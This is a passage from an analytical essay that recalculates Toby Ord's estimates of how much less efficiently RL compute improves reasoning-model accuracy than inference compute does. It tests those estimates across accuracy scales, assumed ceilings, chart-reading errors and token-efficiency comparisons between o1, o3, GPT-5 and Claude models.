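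If almost any S-shaped learning process looks like both curves over a short stretch, as the theorem implies, then a good S-curve fit doesn't show that its asymptote is a real ceiling. Cheng and colleagues note that the fitted asymptote, A, need not be the level that training would eventually reach.

### Fits without a ceiling

A third kind of curve is a straight line in log-error. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested them on 500 others from the same source. They describe their results in terms of a "test loss" L, which follows

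ln L = −k ln C + E,

where E is a constant for each model. In language-model research, "loss" normally means how badly a model predicts the next token. Here L is 1 minus the share of problems solved, which is exactly the error rate. Writing p for accuracy gives

−ln(1 − p) = k ln C − E,

so k is the slope of log-error.

This result is a straight line in log-error, which flattens on an ordinary accuracy chart even though its asymptote is 100 percent. Cheng and colleagues nevertheless group it with straight-line fits of accuracy. The published values for base models give a k of about 0.11 for the 72-billion-parameter model, so ten times more RL compute cuts the error rate by 23 percent. That cut adds 18 points of accuracy for a model at 20 percent, 12 points at 50 percent and less than 5 at 80 percent. Halving the error rate takes about 430 times more compute.

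Larger models have a higher k, but the benefit shrinks as they grow. Tan and colleagues fit this with

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀ / N),

where N is the number of parameters. For base models K_max is 0.135 and N₀ is about 13 billion, so a 7-billion-parameter model has a k of only 0.05. They call this trend saturation. It is a limit on how quickly extra RL compute reduces errors, and it doesn't imply a highest possible score.

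Their main fits have an R² above 0.99, but so does an alternative in their appendix that includes a ceiling. The alternative is an S-curve in the amount of training data, with one part of the error that no model can remove and another that depends on model size. It has an R² of 0.995 for each of the five models they list when fitted to only the first 30 percent of training steps. The most accurate base model still got 44 percent of the test problems wrong at the end of training, so we can't tell from these scores whether the remaining errors would eventually disappear. The 4,096-token limit on answers may also have prevented the models from solving some problems.

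Meta has also reported RL gains with no visible plateau. When it announced its Muse Spark model on 8 April 2026, it said its RL training now delivered "smooth, predictable gains" (Fortune, 2026). Cheng and colleagues describe the published curves as straight lines against the logarithm of RL steps. This is consistent with the S-curves from Meta's earlier study, since the middle of an S-curve looks straight. But the scores come from the training problems, and measuring training in steps leaves out any growth in the length of answers.

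### A ceiling that moves

A ceiling can also go out of date as training methods improve. Zhang and colleagues fit S-curves to the scores of thousands of models from many developers, using the equation above in different notation. Their horizontal axis is pre-training compute rather than RL compute, and each curve follows the best models at each level of compute, with about 98 percent of scores at or below it.

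They fitted the curve to the models from one period and checked it against models from the next. The share of new models under the curve differed from the intended share by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 points for a flat line that ignored compute. On four of the six tests, including the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, the boundary hardly moved from one period to the next. The clearest exception was the hardest level of the MATH test, where newer models kept scoring above the old boundary.

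In a second fit, by model size and release date, the estimated best attainable score for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3 to 94 percent on the hardest MATH problems and from 15 to 52 percent on MMLU-Pro between the beginning and end of the data. A ceiling fitted to the early mathematics results for small models would have reflected the training methods of the time. The same may be true of any ceiling estimated from o1's RL curve.

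Leaked test problems could also make a boundary appear to move, so Zhang and colleagues checked for them on AIME 2025. They reasoned that if scores on two tests both follow S-curves in compute, with floors at 0 and ceilings at 100 percent, then the log-odds of one score should be a straight line in the log-odds of the other. They used MATH-500 as the second test and fitted

logit(AIME 2025) = α + β × logit(MATH-500) + γ × (1 if the model came out after the exam, otherwise 0).

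A positive γ would mean that models released after 6 February 2025, when the exam problems became available, did better on AIME than their MATH-500 scores predicted. All the models came out after MATH-500, so leaks from that test could affect both groups. Across 90 models with overlapping MATH-500 scores, γ was positive, but the p-value was 0.15, so a difference at least this large would arise fairly often by chance. The authors found no clear evidence of leaks but could not rule out a modest effect.

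This test is less direct than the comparison between the 2024 and 2025 papers described earlier. Newer models may be better at hard competition problems because they had more RL, which would raise γ even without a leak. The method also depends on the assumed ceilings. If wrong answer keys or a token limit put the real ceiling of MATH-500 below 100 percent, the line relating the two benchmarks would bend even if no model had seen any AIME problems.

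## The o1 and o3 slopes recalculated

Ord took three readings from OpenAI's charts, each covering a different range of accuracy, so the choice of scale or ceiling could change the comparison between RL and inference compute. The ratios below are new calculations from those readings, and neither Ord nor OpenAI published them.

### The ratio on three scales

On the o1 inference plot, accuracy rises from 20 to 80 percent over two orders of magnitude, or 30 points per order. In log-odds, it rises from −1.386 to 1.386, a gain of 2.77, or 1.386 per order. In log-error, it rises from 0.223 to 1.609, or 0.693 per order.

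The o1 RL plot covers the same two orders of magnitude but rises only from 33 to 66 percent. In log-odds, that is a rise from −0.708 to 0.663, or 0.686 per order of magnitude. Dividing 1.386 by 0.686 gives a ratio of 2.02. The o3 chart rises from 26 to 88 percent over four orders of magnitude, and the same steps give the rest of the table.

| Scale | Inference slope | RL slope, o1 plot | RL slope, o3 chart | Ratio using o1 plot | Ratio using o3 chart |
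|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 30 | 16.5 | 15.5 | 1.82 | 1.94 |
| Log-odds | 1.386 | 0.686 | 0.760 | 2.02 | 1.83 |
| Log-error | 0.693 | 0.339 | 0.455 | 2.04 | 1.52 |

All six ratios are well above 1, so RL compute improves performance less than inference compute does on all of these scales. In the original essay, Ord called the RL slope "almost exactly half" of the inference slope. It is 55 percent of the inference slope in percentage points and 49 percent in log-odds. Ord's rounded figure is therefore closer to the log-odds result than to the result in percentage points, the scale Ord used.

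The o1 ratio changes only slightly, from 1.82 to 2.02, because the inference range (20 to 80 percent) and the RL range (33 to 66 percent) have midpoints of 50 and 49.5 percent. Log-odds stretch scores more the further they are from 50 percent, so they stretch the wider inference range about 11 percent more per point on average, which accounts for the whole change. Log-error gives nearly the same ratio as log-odds because log-odds equal log-error plus ln p, and each of those two terms contributes half of the gain over a range centred on 50 percent.

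The o3 chart ends much closer to 100 percent than the o1 chart does. The RL curve's rise from 80 to 88 percent makes up 13 percent of its total gain in percentage points, 20 percent in log-odds and 28 percent in log-error. The inference curve stops at 80 percent, so the RL curve looks steeper beside it on scales that give more weight to progress near 100 percent. Krajewski and colleagues' formula implies a third log scale, −ln(−ln p). On that scale the o1 ratio is 2.01, almost the same as in log-odds and log-error, and the o3 ratio is 1.68, between its values on those two scales.

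The choice of scale also affects how well the two RL slopes agree, and that agreement was a large part of Ord's case. The o3 slope is 6 percent shallower than the o1 slope when measured in percentage points, but 11 percent steeper in log-odds and 34 percent steeper in log-error. Using log-error therefore implies either that RL became noticeably more effective over the longer run or that the two charts aren't comparable.

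### Reading the inference plot at 33 and 66 percent

The o1 slopes can be compared without choosing an accuracy scale. In the RL plot, accuracy rises from 33 to 66 percent over two orders of magnitude of compute. The inference plot runs from 20 to 80 percent, so one could measure how many orders of magnitude separate the same two scores there. Two divided by that number is the ratio of RL to inference compute, in orders of magnitude, needed for the same gain. Rescaling accuracy can't change this ratio, by the earlier argument for comparing compute at equal accuracy.

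Ord gives only the end points of the inference plot, so the ratios in the table above depend on guesses about how its two orders of magnitude divide between the middle and the ends. A straight line in percentage points puts 1.10 orders of magnitude, or about 12.6x, between 33 and 66 percent. A straight line in log-odds puts 0.99 there, and one in log-error puts 0.98. These distances produce the ratios of 1.82, 2.02 and 2.04, respectively. A measured distance of 0.9 would give a ratio of 2.22, and one of 1.2 would give 1.67.

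The same method works less well for the o3 chart. The inference readings stop at 80 percent, so they don't show how much thinking time o1 would need to go from 80 to 88. The comparison would have to stop at 80 too, and it would still use scores from two different versions of AIME.

### Assuming a lower ceiling

The log-odds ratios above assume a ceiling of 100 percent. With a lower ceiling A, the log-odds of a score p become ln(p / (A − p)), which is much higher when p is close to A. A score of 88 percent has log-odds of 1.99 with a ceiling of 100 percent and 3.78 with a ceiling of 90 percent.

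The next table repeats the log-odds calculation with several ceilings. In the "RL only" column, the inference curve keeps its ceiling of 100 percent.

| Assumed ceiling | o3 chart, both curves | o3 chart, RL only | o1 plots, both curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.83 | 1.83 | 2.02 |
| 95% | 1.71 | 1.58 | 2.06 |
| 90% | 1.42 | 1.18 | 2.14 |
| 89% | 1.28 | 1.03 | 2.16 |

Assuming a ceiling of 90 percent for RL alone removes most of the difference between the two kinds of compute, and assuming 89 percent removes nearly all of it. As the assumed ceiling approaches the last score, 88 percent, the RL slope grows without limit, so one could get any ratio by picking a ceiling close enough to that score.

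A shared ceiling moves the o1 ratio in the opposite direction, because the inference curve comes closest to the top on those plots. With a shared ceiling of 90 percent, the RL slope is also 50 percent steeper on the o3 chart than on the o1 plot. If RL was about equally effective in both cases, this difference is a reason to doubt the assumption of a shared ceiling.

A shared ceiling of 90 percent would have to come from something that limits a model however it spends its compute, such as faulty answer keys or a few problems beyond the model's reach. Faulty keys can't explain such a ceiling on AIME 2025. In its o3 launch post, OpenAI reports single-try scores of 98.4 percent for o3 and 99.5 percent for o4-mini, a smaller model, when both could run Python code. OpenAI warns against comparing these with scores achieved without tools, but they show that the answer key allows a score far above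 90 percent. Problems beyond the model's reach are a more plausible cause, since three on a 30-problem test would be enough. However, o1 scored 93 percent on AIME 2024 when OpenAI picked among 1,000 answers per problem, so it could sometimes solve at least that share of the problems. A shared ceiling of 90 percent would therefore have to apply only to single answers.

A ceiling for RL alone is easier to defend. If OpenAI tested every checkpoint with the same limit on thinking, gains from RL could level off even though longer thinking would still have helped. The training method can also set a limit. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* found that the fitted ceiling depended on the loss function, the formula that turns rewards into changes in the model. Two newer loss functions reached a much higher ceiling than the widely used DAPO when added to the paper's early baseline,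 but switching the finished method back to DAPO made little difference to the ceiling.

But a ceiling of 90 needs evidence from the curve itself, which is hard to get. Cheng and colleagues say that the plateau of an S-curve usually appears only late in training, and most RL runs don't have enough compute to reach it. Even a good fit would leave too much uncertainty. With the Meta team's error margin of 2 points, a fitted ceiling of 90 for the o3 chart means the true ceiling could be as high as 92, which gives an RL-only ratio of 1.38, or as low as 88, a score that o3 had already reached. The o3 chart also combines the training of o1 and o3, and there's no particular reason to expect both models to have the same ceiling.

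There is one rough check. The o1 part of the chart ends three orders of magnitude along, with one order to go. Drawing each curve through the same two end points, 26 and 88 percent, gives a different prediction for o1's score at that point:

| Curve through 26 and 88 percent | Predicted score at the end of o1's training |
|---|---|
| Straight in percentage points | 72.5% |
| Straight in log-odds, ceiling of 100% | 77% |
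| Straight in log-error | 81% |
| Straight in log-odds, ceiling of 90% | 84% |

In its launch post for o1, OpenAI reported a score of 74 percent on AIME 2024, and Balachandran and colleagues measured 73 percent on AIME 2025. Both scores are close to the straight line in percentage points and about 10 points below the curve with a ceiling of 90. They are weak evidence against that curve, the assumption that lowers the ratio most, because the released o1 may not match the last o1 point on the chart and test conditions can move an AIME score by several points. Reading the o1 points directly off the chart could make the check much stronger.

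The log-odds ratio also depends on the floor assumed for each curve. The Meta team's fitted S-curve starts from the model's score before RL. OpenAI hasn't published that score for o1, but GPT-4o's 12 percent on AIME is a possible stand-in. With ceilings at 100 percent, using 12 percent as the floor for the o3 RL curve alone lowers the ratio from 1.83 to 1.58. Using it for both curves raises the ratio to 2.01, roughly cancelling the effect of a shared ceiling, because the inference readings start at 20 percent, closest to the floor.

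### Errors in reading the charts

Ord's readings are approximate, since a dot on a small chart could plausibly be misread by three percentage points. That is slightly less than one problem on a year's two AIME papers. The table shows how the ratio changes if both RL end points are off by three points in opposite directions and the inference readings stay the same.

| RL readings | Percentage points | Log-odds | Log-error |
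|---|---|---|---|
| o1 plot, 33 to 66% (Ord) | 1.82 | 2.02 | 2.04 |
| o1 plot, 30 to 69% | 1.54 | 1.68 | 1.70 |
| o1 plot, 36 to 63% | 2.22 | 2.50 | 2.53 |
| o3 chart, 26 to 88% (Ord) | 1.94 | 1.83 | 1.52 |
| o3 chart, 23 to 91% | 1.76 | 1.57 | 1.29 |
| o3 chart, 29 to 85% | 2.14 | 2.11 | 1.78 |

For o1, this reading error moves the percentage-point ratio across a range of 0.68, about three times the difference between the three scales. For o3, the reading error and the choice of scale have about the same effect. Misreading the o3 chart matters less in percentage points because the gain is almost twice as large, so the same 6 points are a smaller share of it. This advantage is smaller in log-error, because reading 91 percent instead of 88 means a quarter fewer mistakes.

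Errors in the same direction change the ratio much less. If both o1 RL readings were 3 points too low, the ratio would stay at 1.82 in percentage points and at 2.02 in log-odds, though it would fall to 1.91 in log-error.

The inference readings matter at least as much, because both columns of ratios depend on them. If the o1 inference readings are 23 and 77 percent instead of 20 and 80, the o1 ratio in percentage points falls to 1.64, and if they are 17 and 83 percent, it rises to 2.0. If all four o1 readings are off by 3 points in the least favourable directions, the ratio could be anywhere from 1.38 to 2.44. Independent errors would partly cancel, but even in this worst case the ratio stays above 1.

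Errors along the horizontal axis change the ratio proportionally. If the RL plot covered 2.2 orders of magnitude instead of 2.0, the ratio would be 2.0 instead of 1.82.

### From ratios to amounts of compute

Ord uses the ratio as an exponent, so if it is 1.5 instead of 2, matching 100x more inference compute takes 1,000x more RL compute instead of 10,000x.

The stakes are highest in a calculation that Ord makes about new generations of models. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 used about 100x more pre-training compute. How much more RL compute would bring a gain of that size? Ord takes an exchange rate between training and inference from Jones (2021), a study of board games, and from Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), who both estimated that it takes about 1,000x more inference compute to match 100x more training compute. Doubling the three orders of magnitude for inference gives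 six for RL, or 1,000,000x. For a general ratio r,

RL factor for a GPT-sized jump = 1,000^r.

| Ratio | Where it comes from | RL compute to match 100x inference | Inference compute that 10x RL is worth | RL compute for a GPT-sized jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.18 | o3 chart, log-odds, 90% ceiling for RL only | 230x | 7.0x | 3,500x |
| 1.42 | o3 chart, log-odds, shared 90% ceiling | 690x | 5.1x | 18,000x |
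| 1.52 | o3 chart, log-error | 1,100x | 4.5x | 36,000x |
| 1.82 | o1 plots, percentage points | 4,400x | 3.5x | 290,000x |
| 2.00 | Ord's rounded figure | 10,000x | 3.2x | 1,000,000x |
| 2.22 | o1 plots, percentage points, RL read as 36 to 63% | 28,000x | 2.8x | 4,600,000x |

The last column varies by a factor of more than 1,000 and the one before it by a factor of 2.5, although both come from the same six ratios. Ord's rule of thumb that 10x more RL is worth about 3x more inference is therefore fairly reliable, to within about a factor of two. The million-fold figure is not, because it extends the same uncertain slope over six orders of magnitude, while the longest RL curve covers four.

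The RL compute needed for a GPT-sized jump also depends on a second exponent. Going from 100x to 1,000x is an exponent of 1.5, which comes from estimates by Jones and by Villalobos and Atkinson that predate reasoning models. If the true exponent were 1.25, the jump would take 100,000x more RL compute even at a ratio of 2. Under Ord's post, the commenter who had objected to the information-efficiency argument guessed that RL scales worse than pre-training by a power of 1.5 to 2, whereas Ord's figures imply a power of 3. On the commenter's guess, the jump would take between 1,000x and 10,000x more RL compute.

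Correcting for the accuracy scale does not make a GPT-sized jump through RL alone practical for xAI, which trained Grok 4 on 200,000 GPUs in a single data centre. Ord calculated that a million-fold increase would require the company to replace every GPU with five new data centres of the same size and use five years of the world's electricity. A 36,000x increase would require a new data centre for every five or six GPUs and about two months of the world's electricity. Even a 3,500x increase would require 3,500 such data centres. The correction matters more for smaller steps. A 100x increase in RL is worth 10x more inference at a ratio of 2, but 21x at a ratio of 1.52.

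### Epoch AI's objections

Epoch AI's newsletter *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) advises taking Ord's 10,000x figure "with a grain of salt". It calls the comparison interesting but finds it hard to draw strong conclusions because there are so few data points, the numbers were removed from the axes, and outsiders can't see details that often affect scaling trends.

The version of the o1 plots in Ord's paper shows relative compute, which is enough to calculate a slope, so the complaint about the axes is partly answered. The reading errors above suggest that the complaint about the number of points is still valid.

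Epoch AI puts more weight on the claim that the RL slope depends on the training method. Its example is a chart from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* comparing the paper's ScaleRL method with several others. With accuracy in plain percentage points, ScaleRL's curve is more than twice as steep as that of GRPO, the method DeepSeek used. If OpenAI had found an improvement of that size and the inference slope had stayed the same, the o1 ratio would fall from 1.82 to 0.91. Matching 100x more inference would then take only about 66x more RL. Nothing in the tables above, including the 89 percent ceiling, has such a large effect.

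It is uncertain how far this applies to OpenAI. Epoch AI acknowledges that the runs used much less compute than o1 and o3. The GRPO run also became unstable partway through, which may have made its curve look worse. The scores come from problems similar to the training problems, not from AIME. Doubling the slope took a combination of changes, and changing one component of the Meta team's finished method usually had a modest effect. With the ceiling held fixed, switching from the DAPO loss to the one ScaleRL uses raised the exponent B from 1.77 to 2.01, which makes the curve about 14 percent steeper.

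Epoch AI also thinks developers have probably made RL considerably more efficient since o3, largely through better and more varied training problems. It argues that OpenAI had little need to make RL efficient for o1 and o3 because RL was a small part of their training cost. This progress is plausible, but there is little public evidence for it. Even if it happened, the o1 and o3 results would still describe what OpenAI got from RL in 2024 and early 2025.

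But Epoch AI also remarks that the returns to inference might be even better than Ord suggests, because his inference slopes mostly come from making a model think longer, and a developer can also draw many answers and pick the best. In OpenAI's figures for o1, going from one answer to the best of 1,000 raised accuracy from 74 to 93 percent, which is 0.51 in log-odds per order of magnitude. That is well below the 1.39 for longer thinking, and below both RL slopes. Drawing more answers raised o1's accuracy further, but it used compute less efficiently than thinking longer.

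In the rest of its critique, Epoch AI agrees with Ord that extra inference is often the more efficient choice for tasks a model can already solve, but argues that the cost doesn't stay high. Reaching about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell about threefold. Epoch AI roughly estimates that costs generally fall five- to tenfold per year. This makes longer reasoning more affordable but doesn't change the ratio between the slopes.

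### Different tests and longer answers

The o3 chart uses a different version of AIME than the o1 plots, so 60 percent on one may not reflect the same ability as 60 percent on the other, even on a new accuracy scale. A uniform difference in difficulty would matter little in log-odds, since it would mostly add a constant to every score. A difference in how widely the problems are spread in difficulty would change the slope itself. If the problems on the o3 version were evenly spread over a range of difficulty 10 percent wider, the same gains in ability would raise scores by about 10 percent fewer points. The RL slope on the o1 version would then have been about 17 instead of 15.5, and the ratio would be 1.76 instead of 1.94. Only the ratios from the o1 plots avoid this problem.

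A larger problem is the growth of answers during RL, which *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) also notes for R1-Zero, a DeepSeek model trained with RL directly after pre-training. If OpenAI let answers grow in the same way when it tested its RL checkpoints, the RL curve includes some gains from inference compute. Roughly,

measured RL slope = slope at fixed length + (growth in length × inference slope),

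where growth in length means the orders of magnitude that answers gain for each order of magnitude of RL compute.

*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) shows how large the second term can be. Its 7-billion-parameter model first went through RL with a limit of 8,000 tokens per answer, so it had to learn to compress its reasoning, and its accuracy fell before recovering. When the researchers raised the limit to 16,000, the average answer grew from 4,000 to about 6,500 tokens within 500 training steps, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 55 to 62 percent. Length and accuracy then levelled off together. The answers had grown by 0.21 orders of magnitude. If this model gained as much from longer thinking as o1 did, 30 points per order of magnitude, the extra length would account for 6.3 of the 7 points. Its inference slope may well be different, but most of the gain could have come from longer answers.

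In the pattern that Ord and the commenter discussed for DeepSeek R1, answer length grows with the square root of RL compute, so 100x more RL makes answers 10x longer. On o1's inference plot, 10x more thinking adds 30 points, while the whole RL gain on the other plot is 33 points. If o1 followed R1's pattern, RL would add only about 3 points at a fixed answer length. This probably overstates the effect of answer length, because an early checkpoint may not be able to use long answers as well as the finished model does.

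If the last point on the o3 chart had 10x more thinking time than the first, in line with the increase that OpenAI's launch post gives for o3, the extra time would account for 1.39 of the total log-odds gain of 3.04. The RL slope would fall from 0.76 to 0.41, and the ratio would rise from 1.83 to 3.4. With 3.16x more thinking time, the ratio would be 2.4.

OpenAI hasn't said how much thinking it allowed at each point. In its o1 launch post, it says it used the highest thinking setting unless otherwise specified, but o1's reported score of 74 percent is between the highest scores on the RL plot (66 percent) and the inference plot (80 percent). The two plots therefore probably don't end with the same model and thinking setting.

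Whether to subtract the effect of longer answers depends on what a developer wants to know. RL taught the model to use the extra length, so the effect belongs in an estimate of how much another round of RL will raise the model's score. Estimating what RL adds at a given amount of inference compute per question means subtracting the effect, which requires a training curve measured with a fixed number of tokens.

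## Gaps between models: points gained and tokens saved

OpenAI hasn't published a training curve measured with a fixed number of tokens. But anyone can run finished models and plot the share of problems they solve against the number of tokens they write. The vertical gap between two models on such a chart is how many more points one scores when both write the same number of tokens. The horizontal gap is the ratio of the tokens they need to reach the same accuracy. Rescaling accuracy changes the vertical gap but not the horizontal one, which compares token counts at equal accuracy.

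If the two models' trends are parallel straight lines against the logarithm of tokens, then

points gained = slope × log₁₀(factor of tokens saved).

A model that needs a third as many tokens as another to reach the same accuracy leads by about 14 points where accuracy rises 30 points with each tenfold increase in tokens, and by about 5 points where it rises 10.

### Ord's split of the first reasoning gains

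Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025) uses vertical gaps to find out how much of the improvement in early reasoning models came from RL itself and how much from longer reasoning. The comparison required a reasoning model and the ordinary model it was built from. Ord used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and assumed its base was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the real base was better than that version, some of the gain Ord attributes to RL came from elsewhere.

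Ord plotted 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy at several reasoning lengths, drew a straight trend line through the points and extended it to the length of the base model's answers. The "RL boost" is the gap between the base model and the line at that length, which is the gain at a fixed number of tokens. The inference boost is the further gain along the line to the longest reasoning. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard school competition problems, the RL boost was 6 points and the inference boost was 28, with the longest answers about 30 times as long as the base model's. The boosts were 9 and 15 points on GPQA Diamond, a version of the graduate-level science test, and 4 and 45 points on OTIS Mock AIME.

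Epoch AI's *OTIS Mock AIME 2024-2025* describes the test as 45 problems written by students in an olympiad training programme to imitate AIME. Answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing is as unlikely to work as on the real contest.

We also need the starting scores to convert the split to another scale. Epoch AI's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet* page lists the base model at 57 percent on MATH Level 5, 55 on GPQA Diamond and 8 on OTIS Mock AIME. Adding Ord's boosts to these gives the other scores in the table, which match Epoch AI's figures for 3.7 Sonnet to within a point. The last three columns show RL's share of the total gain. The log-odds and log-error shares are new calculations.

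| Test | Base model | With RL, same length | With long reasoning | RL share, points | RL share, log-odds | RL share, log-error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 57% | 63% | 91% | 18% | 12% | 10% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55% | 64% | 79% | 38% | 33% | 29% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 8% | 12% | 57% | 8% | 17% | 6% |

Switching to log-odds doubles RL's share on OTIS Mock AIME, because the RL boost there occurs at scores close to zero, where log-odds stretch the scale most. On MATH Level 5, RL's share falls by a third, because the inference boost ends at 91 percent and log-odds stretch it more than the RL boost. Correcting GPQA Diamond scores for guessing raises RL's log-odds share from 33 to 36 percent.

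RL's share in log-odds depends heavily on the starting score when that score is near the floor. If the same boosts of 4 and 45 points had begun at 2 percent instead of 8, RL's share would be 29 percent. One problem on a 45-problem test is worth 2.2 points, so the base model's true level could easily be 6 or 10 percent. With the other two scores unchanged, RL's share would be 25 percent if the true level were 6 percent, and 8 percent if it were 10 percent.

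The base model's GPQA Diamond score is also uncertain. Epoch AI measured 55 percent (±3 points) over 16 runs, while Anthropic reported 65 percent. At 65 percent, the base model would sit slightly above Ord's trend line, which would make the RL boost negative. Anthropic's test conditions would probably have raised 3.7 Sonnet's scores too, so the higher figure doesn't show that RL did nothing. But a vertical gap of 9 points is only meaningful if the same evaluator tests both models in the same way.

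### Whether the RL boost is smaller under any sigmoid

Ord recognised that the lopsided result on OTIS Mock AIME was partly due to the straight trend line, since a real trend must flatten as it nears zero. But Ord added that the RL boost stays substantially smaller than the inference boost "no matter what kind of sigmoid we fit".

This remark is about the shape of the trend line. A different trend line would change the middle of the three scores in each row of the table, whereas a different scale would change none of them. The middle score is extrapolated because 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as the base model, even with extended thinking switched off.

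Ord's line for OTIS Mock AIME rises about 30 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. If the version without extended thinking writes 2.5 times as many tokens as the base model, the line puts its score at roughly 24 percent. A logistic curve through that point and the final 57 percent gives 16 percent at the base model's length, where the line gives 12. Using the curve doubles the estimated RL boost to about 8 points, which is 16 percent of the total gain in points and 28 percent in log-odds.

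The RL boost also has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the type of curve. If accuracy never falls as answers get longer, the trend at the base model's length can't be higher than the score without extended thinking. On Ord's line that score is between 21 and 26 percent, depending on whether the answers are two or three times as long. The RL boost is then at most 13 to 18 points out of 49, so in percentage points Ord's statement is right for every rising curve. In log-odds, the same limit is 41 to 51 percent of the gain. An even split would require a completely flat curve over the range with no data, which is hard to believe.

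Changing the scale could make the RL boost larger than the inference boost, but only if the new scale stretched the range from 8 to 12 percent, which the RL boost covers, far more than the range from 12 to 57 percent, which the inference boost covers. In the o1 plots, the whole RL gain lay inside the inference gain, so no increasing scale could make the RL gain larger. With log-odds measured from a floor above zero, the two boosts here are equal only if the floor is 7.8 percent, just below the base model's score. If every model could reliably solve the same 3 of the 45 problems, the floor would be 6.7 percent and RL's share of the combined boost would be 33 percent.

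### Why Epoch AI found an even split

Ord took the data from Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI, who had divided the same gains roughly in half in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. They measured each gain by the extra pre-training compute that would have produced it, which they call the compute-equivalent gain. They fitted an S-curve to ordinary models' scores against pre-training compute and used the curve to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would need to match the reasoning model. They divided that amount by the compute used for the reasoning model's predecessor. The gain for reasoning models was around 10x, with estimates from 1x to 100x.

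To separate the gains from training and inference, Ho and Berg compared 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. They attributed the whole gain from the base model to the version without extended thinking to training. As they acknowledged, that version wrote longer answers than the base model, so part of the gain they attributed to training came from extra inference.

On Ord's line for OTIS Mock AIME, the step from the base model to the version without extended thinking is 13 to 18 points, or 27 to 37 percent of the total. In log-odds it is 41 to 51 percent, close to Ho and Berg's even split. The match probably arises because they converted scores into compute with an S-curve, which stretches low scores much as log-odds do. The disagreement therefore seems to come from how to count the extra tokens and how to scale the scores. Ord's treatment of the tokens is clearly better, because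 it attributes all the extra length to inference. Which scale is best is harder to settle, but with Ord's token accounting, RL's share stays well below half on all three scales in the table.

### A gap that depends on the token budget

The split also depends on the answer length at which the models are compared. Ord compares the two Claude models at the length of the base model's short answers. If the base model were instead forced to write 30 times as many tokens and gained nothing from them, 3.7 Sonnet would lead by the full 49 points on OTIS Mock AIME at that length, and the same method would attribute the entire gain to RL. Both results are valid, because RL made long reasoning useful, so its effect is small with short answers and large with long ones.

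Newer models show a similar pattern. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. On the five non-cybersecurity benchmarks, they allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, ten to a thousand times the usual limits. They also compared three successive models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI under identical conditions. Newer generations usually did better at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and were more reliable. A comparison at a small budget can miss much of this lead. The team, based mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, recommends comparing generations across the same wide range of token budgets.

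Horizontal gaps can vary along the curve too, since the saving at 30 percent accuracy may differ from the saving at 60. Measuring them also requires a trend line that reaches the accuracy in question. On Ord's straight line for OTIS Mock AIME, a boost of 4 points is equivalent to using 1.4 times fewer tokens. On the logistic curve, it is equivalent to using almost 4 times fewer, because the curve is so flat near the bottom. Rescaling the scores doesn't change either figure, but the chart has no data at that end to show which is right.

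### Tokens saved between o1, o3 and GPT-5

OpenAI's charts for later models are better suited to a horizontal comparison, because each model's curve covers some of the same accuracies as the next one's. Ord measured the distance between the curves for o1 and o3 and found that o3 reached the same scores about 3 times more cheaply. OpenAI had trained o3 with roughly ten times as much RL compute. If 10x more RL is worth 3x more inference, the ratio between them in orders of magnitude is

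1 / log₁₀(3) = 2.1,

close to the ratio Ord found from the slopes. This is useful support, because it doesn't depend on how the scores are scaled or on the end points of the o1 and o3 training curves.

The saving may be in cost rather than tokens. Ord treats the chart as showing performance against tokens, but OpenAI titled the o1 and o3 charts in its launch post "Cost vs performance". If the axis shows cost, the saving in tokens also depends on each model's price per token. If o3's price per token were a third lower than o1's, for example, a threefold saving in cost would be only a twofold saving in tokens, and the ratio would rise from 2.1 to 3.3.

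Ord found that o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to match it on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports that GPT-5 performed better than o3 with 50 to 80 percent fewer output tokens, so o3 used 2 to 5 times as many. Because GPT-5 also scored higher, the saving at equal accuracy should be somewhat larger.

But OpenAI has not disclosed how much RL compute went into GPT-5. Ord writes that the saving "would fit the expected pattern" of another tenfold increase. The tenfold figure is therefore an assumption, and the comparison can't confirm the exchange rate without a separate estimate of the increase in RL compute. The next table shows the ratio that various increases would imply.

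| Increase in RL compute from o3 to GPT-5 | 2x fewer tokens | 3x fewer tokens | 5x fewer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 10x | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 30x | 4.9 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| 100x | 6.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 |

At 3x, RL would have been as effective as inference or nearly so, and at 100x it would have been far worse than Ord claims. The token counts are not evidence for one row over another.

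The saving also varies by test. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares the two models on CogniLoad, a reasoning test, where GPT-5 wrote an average of 6,897 tokens per answer and o3 wrote 5,869. GPT-5 was also more accurate, with 92 percent against 89, so which model is more efficient at equal accuracy depends on how many more tokens o3 would need to gain 3 points. If o3's accuracy rises 30 points per order of magnitude in tokens, it would need about 7,400, and GPT-5 saves almost nothing. If it rises only 10 points, as it well might so close to the ceiling, o3 would need about 11,700, or 1.7 times as many as GPT-5.

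### Other ways to save tokens

Even a perfectly measured horizontal gap between two released models includes every difference between them. If the savings multiply, then

log(total saving) = log(saving from RL) + log(saving from everything else).

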